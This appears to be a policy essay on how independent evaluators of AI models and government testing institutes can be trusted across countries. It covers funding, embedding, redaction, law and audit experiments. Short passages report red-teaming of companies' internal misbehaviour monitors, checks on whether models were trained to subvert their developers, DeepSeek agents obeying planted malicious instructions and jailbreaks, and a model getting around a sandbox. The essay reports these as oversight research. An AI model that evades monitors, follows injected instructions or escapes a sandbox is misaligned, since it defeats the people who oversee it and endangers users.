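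Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of experts. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning, when Balesni worked for Apollo Research and Korbak for the UK AI Security Institute. Both later joined OpenAI, which had dismissed them by the autumn of 2026. Such careers are not improper, and a developer's safety team may be much better for hiring people who know how to detect its models' misbehaviour. But an evaluator who might later apply for a job at OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it. AI companies pay extremely well, and Barnes says their salaries have made it harder for METR to recruit.

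Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

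Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. American law disqualifies an audit firm if a member of its audit team for a listed company becomes one of that company's senior financial officers within a year of working on the audit. A year's wait might be a problem for an AI evaluator, because much of what a specialist knows about models would be out of date by the end of it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them. Someone who has just left a developer could test other companies' models immediately but would have to wait before testing the former employer's models.

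### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These "embedded" evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model's training, follow release decisions and talk to the people who make them. The pledges are consistent with the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed later that month to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

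Such access can reveal faults that no test of a finished product would. Companies use monitoring systems to catch misbehaviour by the AI agents they run internally, and the public can't try to fool those systems. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar exercise in March.

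The companies then had to decide how much embedded evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but did redact confidential information.

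Ten days later Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

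OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether anyone would detect a model that planned to do so. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs instead of giving evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so the programme may go further.

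| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can dispute the redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |
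| OpenAI's pilot (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The first tier is in tension with SecureBio's published principles, under which SecureBio keeps control of its analysis and developers may not redact unfavourable results. If Anthropic withholds approval, SecureBio will have to choose between following its principles and honouring its contract.

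METR's 5 November review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how access to private material helps an evaluator check a developer's claims, and how redaction keeps the public from doing the same. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement may have been literally true, but readers would hardly have guessed a figure so close to two, and only someone with access could have corrected that impression. Brinsa complains that the public still received METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it.

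A redaction does less harm if readers know how much it matters. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it says otherwise. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions at OpenAI. These statements are a good safeguard against a company deleting an awkward paragraph, because the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing.

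Embedding also brings evaluators closer to the people they judge. After six months in the same office, an evaluator may share the staff's view of which risks are serious, and will find it harder to accuse a helpful colleague of carelessness. The usual remedy is rotation. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate off after five years, but a shorter period would make sense in AI. Replacing half of a six-person team each year would bring in new perspectives while keeping three people who know the company's systems.

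To protect secrets, the companies and evaluators are considering a ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once, according to Reuters. This could make evaluators more dependent, because an evaluator with a single client has far more to lose by offending it. The ban would also divide the few qualified teams among the developers, leaving less choice if one arrangement fails.

### Protecting the people who talk

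Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain what the documents leave out, so they need employees who feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Even if OpenAI is right, its employees may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

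METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive about using the answers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but in practice an employee who reveals a problem has to rely on Apollo to prove it some other way.

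A company can close the accounts of researchers who have no contract with it, or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use, if they try to make a public model misbehave. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith research that apply only if the researchers follow accepted practices. The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of this, in which developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test under its terms and publish what they find. The promise does not cover evaluators who, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse customers' data.

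### How much an audit can establish

Independent audits can deserve different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues, in work led by the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

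AVERI's paper places the best current practice at level 1, which it recommends as a baseline for frontier AI. Companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach level 2, which requires more private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. METR's access at Anthropic probably puts its work there above level 1. But an auditor who can't see a model's architecture, and who learns about training from company systems and staff, can't rule out that someone has withheld an important fact.

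These levels would help a foreign government interpret an audit report. "An independent audit found no serious problems" could describe four days of testing a chatbot or four months of work inside the company, and a stated level would show which was closer. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. Their experience makes it more useful, but their employers have an interest in ambitious audits because they would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

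### What the law requires

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation. Illinois' SB 315 will change that by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Because the date is fixed, audit firms can hire and train people before the audits begin. Australia's planned duty to allow independent evaluation could have a similar effect.

Signatories to Europe's voluntary Code of Practice commit to having adequately qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the Code's process. The second applies if the developer searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow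 for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for a failed search is understandable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could offer four days of access and no right to publish, wait for serious evaluators to decline, and report that its search had failed. The EU's AI Office can guard against this by asking to see the terms of the offer as well as the public call.

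Two California bills address private oversight of AI. AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors enrolled with a state agency and let people report misconduct by those auditors. Customers could then see who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone is accountable for the work. Enrolment is much weaker than accreditation, though, because it doesn't show that an auditor can find a dangerous ability in a model. SB 813, as its sponsor first drafted it in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits. If developers can choose among competing bodies, the least demanding one will have a commercial advantage.

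"Independent" also needs a definition, and existing definitions differ. Anthropic says evaluators "shouldn’t hold equity in the company they’re evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should similarly be free from financial, operational and managerial dependence on the developer, and the developer should not control their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors "free from commercial or political influence", which is broader and harder to check. The open letter's condition on other business is the easiest to apply to Accenture, because an outsider can look for a second contract but can't easily measure dependence. A good legal definition would combine that condition with a ban on payment linked to results and a limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer.

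### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these remedies work comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state had for years required its more polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

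Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old audit system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes together. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

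Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors chose readings to suit their clients.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

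### What carries over to a market with few evaluators

The Gujarat results suggest that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt a whole profession, and that changing it helps quickly. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as those auditors did. The documented problems in AI are short tests, narrow scope, approval rights and redactions, which mostly arise before there are results to falsify. Random assignment would do little about these problems, because a randomly chosen evaluator who also had only four days would produce an equally thin report.

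Gujarat's regulator could also require a plant to admit its auditor. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to be tested. Random assignment therefore requires a law, or at least a contract that the developer signs before it knows its evaluator.

Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret for AI evaluations than for chimney emissions. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, and although emissions vary from day to day, a very different reading is strong evidence that the original report was false. In the first joint exercise, the Singaporean and American institutes got different scores on the same maths test because of innocent differences in method. Anyone checking an AI evaluator would need its code and full logs to tell bias from an honest choice of settings.

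The small number of audits is a further difficulty. Suppose a checker repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, and always recognises a false report. An auditor who falsifies *n* reports then gets caught with probability

1 − 0.8^*n*.

An auditor that issues ten false reports has an 89% chance of being caught, compared with 36% for an AI evaluator that issues only two reports a year, both false. To deter the evaluator as strongly, the checker would have to repeat about two in three of its audits, using experts who are as scarce as the evaluators.

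Random assignment might work first in areas where several teams have similar skills, such as automated tests of hacking ability. If only two teams in the world can properly assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one has a contract with the developer, only one team is left to assign. A common funding pool would make an evaluator's income less dependent on a developer's approval even if there were only three evaluators.

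## Government evaluators and their independence

A government institute doesn't lose a client when its findings displease a developer, but it may still depend on that developer for access to unreleased models. It may also depend on ministers who can change its mandate or dismiss its head, and its government may want domestic AI companies to beat foreign ones.

### Five public bodies

China has no single institute of this kind, so the last row of the table covers several bodies.

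| Body | Legal power | Source of access | Funding | Duty to publish results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Agreements with developers, and public models | British government, about 80 million dollars a year | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None | Agreements with developers, and public models | American government, 10 million dollars a year | An instruction to publish on Chinese models only |
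| EU AI Office | Can demand access, with fines for refusal | The AI Act | EU budget | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | Mostly open-weight models and partners' products | Government grants to a university centre | None |
| Chinese state-linked testers | The internet regulator can hold up a launch | Registration rules, and companies that ask for a test | The state, and fees in some cases | None |

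The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its influence comes from its skill and connections. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her dual role makes it more likely that a worrying result reaches someone who can act on it, but it also puts the institute close to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In July 2025 the institute's parent department signed an agreement with OpenAI on data centres and the use of AI in public services.

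CAISI is part of NIST, an agency in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test in classified settings, which few private evaluators could do. But no law guarantees that it will continue to exist, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out.

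CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times its budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), or almost six times, according to Transformer. METR recently took half a year to raise seven times CAISI's annual budget.

Politics has disrupted CAISI more than lack of money has. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares, which is the usual remedy for such a conflict. His successor left within months, and the head of NIST now also runs CAISI. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

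Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring CAISI more attention and money, and both could happen. The article gives no example of an altered finding, so the critics' fear is based on the opportunity to interfere.

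The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, but they must be independent of AI providers.

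That rule doesn't make the experts independent of the Commission, which appoints them and also promotes the European AI industry. If they were stricter with OpenAI than with Mistral AI of France, outsiders might not notice, because Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, a remedy that CAISI's critics lack. There is still little record by which to judge how the Commission uses its powers.

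Singapore placed its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. The institute has no power over developers, but it has led parts of all three joint exercises. Singapore has no domestic frontier AI company to protect, although it does court foreign AI firms as investors.

China ties AI testing more closely to industrial policy. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which assesses AI products, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job includes developing the industry. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests of American and Chinese models in 2025, but it also develops its own models. The Standard reports that China relies on security assessments and outside testing and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

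### The American framework that few people have read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that Europe's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations, but "up to 30 days" could also mean a much shorter period, such as four days.

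A White House official announced on 3 August that the tests measuring the hacking ability of the most advanced American models were ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

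The text of the White House's AI framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were pressing for answers about it in October, and Gold (2026) described it as still secret in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. No later publication is known.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that know the metrics can prepare their models and paperwork months ahead, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that don't. Keeping the hacking tasks secret makes sense because developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the pass mark, the deadlines or the name of the tester.

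The administration has not said publicly who runs the tests. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. CAISI kept testing models internally, so it may well do some of the work under the framework, with the security agencies in charge.

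Calling the tests voluntary is also a little misleading. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's work had little effect on the decision. Officials can therefore restrict a model even if its developer declines a voluntary test, and the developer may never have seen the criteria they use. In August, five Democratic senators asked for a statutory framework.

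The suspension matters for other countries' evaluators too. Read literally, a ban on access by foreign nationals covers the British institute's staff unless the US government makes an exception. Britain's tests of American models may therefore depend on that government as well as on the developers.

Most of what the government has published since August concerns the companies' own controls. On 3 December it met the signatories of September's White House Accord. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. An interagency task force will also report on the risks and opportunities of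 AI. It has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due about the beginning of February.

CAISI has published some guidance again. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The draft fills a gap in the Network's guide, but guidance on method doesn't show how a particular American model performed.

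### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights, but China can't do the same with the best American models. China's state security minister warned in September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure, but Anthropic doesn't publish their weights or offer its services in China.

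America's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and it has released at least four.

| Published | Model | Tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks, also run on four American models | Behind in performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | Eight capability benchmarks, and a censorship test | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
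| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with the British institute | 41 software exploitation tasks, and a simulated attack on a company network | Far behind the best American models at hacking |

The findings on DeepSeek's security would be useful to a buyer in any country. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

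In the same press release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who is in charge of the evaluator, used its results to promote American AI. He said that "American AI dominates" and that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". These claims go well beyond the measurements. A DeepSeek agent's weakness against planted instructions is a reason to restrict what the agent may do, but it has no bearing on whether a bank in Nairobi should prefer American software in general.

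CAISI also tested how often the models repeated what it considers misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Kimi K2 Thinking did so for about 26% of such claims in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. None of the four reports includes a matching test for official American narratives, which a third country might also want.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

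The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best documented of the four. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out a faulty set-up. It also committed itself to the set of benchmarks before it saw the scores. To combine the results, it estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that the probability of success is

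*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

These totals depend on CAISI's decision to include these five fields and weight them equally. DeepSeek V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, and was one point behind on the other. Most of its deficit came from hacking, software and abstract puzzles. An evaluator interested mainly in science and mathematics would have called the two models about equal, as DeepSeek's own report did. CAISI's choice is still defensible, since hacking and software matter for security.

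Two of the tests on which DeepSeek did badly use questions that aren't public. Keeping questions private is a good way to catch a model that has seen the public ones in training, but it also makes the result hard for anyone in China to check.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". According to the article, CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. In the British institute's hacking tests, the gap between leading open-weight models and closed ones narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

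These findings can all be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. The British figure covers only hacking, and a gap measured in months can shrink while the gap in points grows. For example, if the leaders gain 20 points a month and their rivals are ten months behind, the gap is 200 points. If the leaders speed up to 40 points a month and the lag falls to six months, the gap is 240 points.

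UK AISI's results also support CAISI's figure where the two overlap. UK AISI says it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. On a long simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes this result as evidence that open-weight models can look stronger than they are. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI ran the test.

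CAISI has also published results that don't suit Lutnick's message and that an office producing only propaganda would have left out. It found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

### Kimi K3, and the American models without names

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports large gaps between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In the exploitation test, Kimi K3 achieved the hardest goal, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on 20 on average. Allowing for chance, Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks is probably below about 7%. In the simulated attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the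 best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes disclosed that they ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and that the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off safeguards outside the American models to measure full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

However, the assessment does not name the American models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. These models averaged 76.2% on the exploitation test, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. CAISI had named its American reference models in the three earlier reports. Without the names, another institute can't repeat the comparison, and a customer can't learn which American product is best at breaking into browsers.

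The assessment also appeared on 23 July, after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. An exception for Chinese models would fit the Action Plan. If CAISI now makes this exception, readers will learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models from CAISI, but about those of American models mainly from their developers. The overall picture would then be misleading even if each published report were accurate.

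In February 2026 CAISI promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, according to NIST. It also said it would advocate methods reflecting "gold-standard measurement science" and hoped its participation would help "counter authoritarian influence". Other members also serve national interests, usually without saying so. CAISI's statement gives other governments a good reason to ask which results it chose to publish, though it doesn't discredit its measurements.

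The British institute has less reason to favour American models over Chinese ones, and has found faults in both. The Standard reports that researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had got around one of the institute's sandboxes. But Britain is a close American ally and depends on American developers for access to their models, so a Chinese official may not regard the institute as neutral.

### Should a regulator test, or supervise the testers?

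A regulator that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust a developer's contractor. It can also use secrets that no contractor should have, such as details of how nerve agents are made. But testing is expensive, experts can earn much more at AI companies, and a regulator that has cleared a model may be slow to admit it missed something.

The alternative is to approve private evaluators and check their work. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and officials buy some of the cars and test them. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars because officials crash-test cars themselves, but those tests are a check on the carmakers' own certification. Officials can run these checks because anyone can buy a car. A regulator would need a legal right to obtain and test an unreleased AI model.

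The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of this work and supervised it too little. A regulator that stops doing its own testing will eventually have no staff who can tell when someone else's tests are wrong.

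Government testers can also become dependent on industry by buying their tools from outside companies. CAISI developed its chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, under a partnership that FedScoop dates to February 2025. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale. There is no sign that this affected the benchmark's questions, but a regulator should be able to write such a test without help from a company whose largest shareholder is an AI developer.

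I think a regulator should do the weapons tests and the most serious hacking tests itself, leave most other testing to private evaluators, and repeat a sample of their tests. To do this, it needs a modest permanent staff and a right of access. Europe has the right of access, Britain has the staff, and the United States has experts but gives them little money. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the companies hire their own evaluators.

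### What would let one state trust another's evaluator

Publishing test methods is the easiest step. Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs a private AI company, argues for public, standardised tests that outsiders can interpret. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry". Scale's Max Fenkell, however, told FedScoop that governments need tests that are new to the models, because models learn widely shared ones. Evaluators can meet much of both demands by publishing the method and a few sample questions, then releasing the remaining questions when they retire the test.

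A second institute could meanwhile check the secret questions by sampling them. CAISI's hacking benchmark for DeepSeek V4 had 285 challenges. If CAISI had graded 5% of them wrongly, a British team that regraded 50 at random from the logs would find at least one mistake with a probability of about

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Regrading old logs is better than running the model again for finding grading mistakes, because a model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. A new run is better for finding a faulty set-up, but the developer of a closed model would have to allow it.

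Neither check would reveal whether the evaluator ran a benchmark and left it out. CAISI says it fixed its list of tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance, but outsiders cannot verify this. Next time, it could provide proof by depositing the list with a foreign institute before the first run.

Observers could catch other problems. An observer from Singapore who sat with the American team for a week would see whether it spent as much effort finding good prompts for a Chinese model as for an American one. CAISI and the British institute went further and evaluated Kimi K3 jointly. That should reassure other allies, but the Chinese government would probably want an observer from a country it trusts more.

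These checks concern a single evaluation. To find out whether an institute can resist its own government, reviewers would have to ask who appoints its director, who can stop a report, and how often reports have been stopped. AI institutes have no known scheme for this kind of peer review. For nuclear regulators, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts from other countries to examine a regulator that has invited them.

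Japan's experience with nuclear regulation is a warning about relying on outside reviews of a regulator's independence. The Japanese nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2007, visiting reviewers judged it effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

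Reviewers from other AI institutes would have the same reasons to be polite, since they would be reviewed in turn and need their hosts' cooperation in the Network. They should therefore report facts that leave little room for politeness, such as how many evaluations an institute completed, how many it published, and why it withheld each of the others. These facts would show whether CAISI has withheld results on American models while publishing those on Chinese ones.

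## Whether shared protocols reduce duplicated testing

An authority that trusts a foreign institute still has to decide how much of the institute's work it can reuse. Governments often promise that cooperation will reduce duplicated testing, but tests overlap for different reasons, and only some of the overlap is wasteful.

Suppose the British and American institutes run the same 40 hacking challenges on the same version of a model, with the same settings, only because each must report to its own government. The second run wastes money and experts' time because it adds almost no information.

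Regulators can also use similar tests to answer different legal questions. The EU's AI Office might send a model hundreds of hostile prompts to find out whether its developer has dealt with the systemic risks. A South Korean regulator might send similar prompts to a hospital product built on that model to find out whether it is safe for patients. The Korean regulator can't answer its question from the EU's results, because the product has its own data, filters and permissions.

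Institutes also repeat tests to catch errors, such as the one in Singapore's first maths score. A shared protocol that let one institute test alone would remove this check.

The public record contains few clear cases of wasteful duplication. The British and American institutes used different hacking challenges when they tested OpenAI's o1, and they later divided up the subjects. Waste could still grow as more authorities get access to the same models. The American institute signed agreements on 5 May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Three months later, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate the same companies' models.

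### From a common method to a common decision

Authorities can share a test method, the test data, the result, or the decision based on it. The later the stage they share, the less work each authority has to do itself.

| What they share | What each authority still does | Whether it exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Runs the test, interprets it and decides | Yes: the Network's guide, common software and the joint exercises |
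| Data | Checks another authority's evidence, then decides | Partly: some published reports, and logs exchanged in joint tests |
| Result | Decides what another authority's score means under its own law | Informally at most |
| Decision | Watches for new problems | Only within the EU |

A shared protocol reduces duplicated testing only when someone relies on it to skip a test. If five institutes follow the same protocol but each runs its own test, there are still five tests, although the institutes can share code and compare scores.

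Sharing data goes further than sharing protocols. When ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form the Network, the Atlantic Council saw this as groundwork for pooling expertise, datasets and infrastructure. It also noted that specialists had not yet agreed on what "red-teaming" means for AI. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported that early in 2026 members had settled several principles but not what information to share. Confidentiality is one obstacle. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that protects it.

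Countries usually sign a mutual recognition agreement so that they can depend on each other to accept results. Such agreements can also cover inspections, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreement*. The EU and the United States have one for medicine factories. They first agreed on the idea in 1998, but American officials assessed the inspectors of each EU country separately and did not recognise those of every country until 2019.

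No two countries are known to have a mutual recognition agreement on AI evaluations. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act leaves room for one. *Recital 127*, as reproduced by the European Commission, supports the mutual recognition of conformity assessments wherever the assessor is based, provided the assessor meets the Act's requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU.

Such an agreement would have a limited effect, because most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, so there will be no outside assessor to recognise. It would mainly help with biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices. It wouldn't cover tests of whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models.

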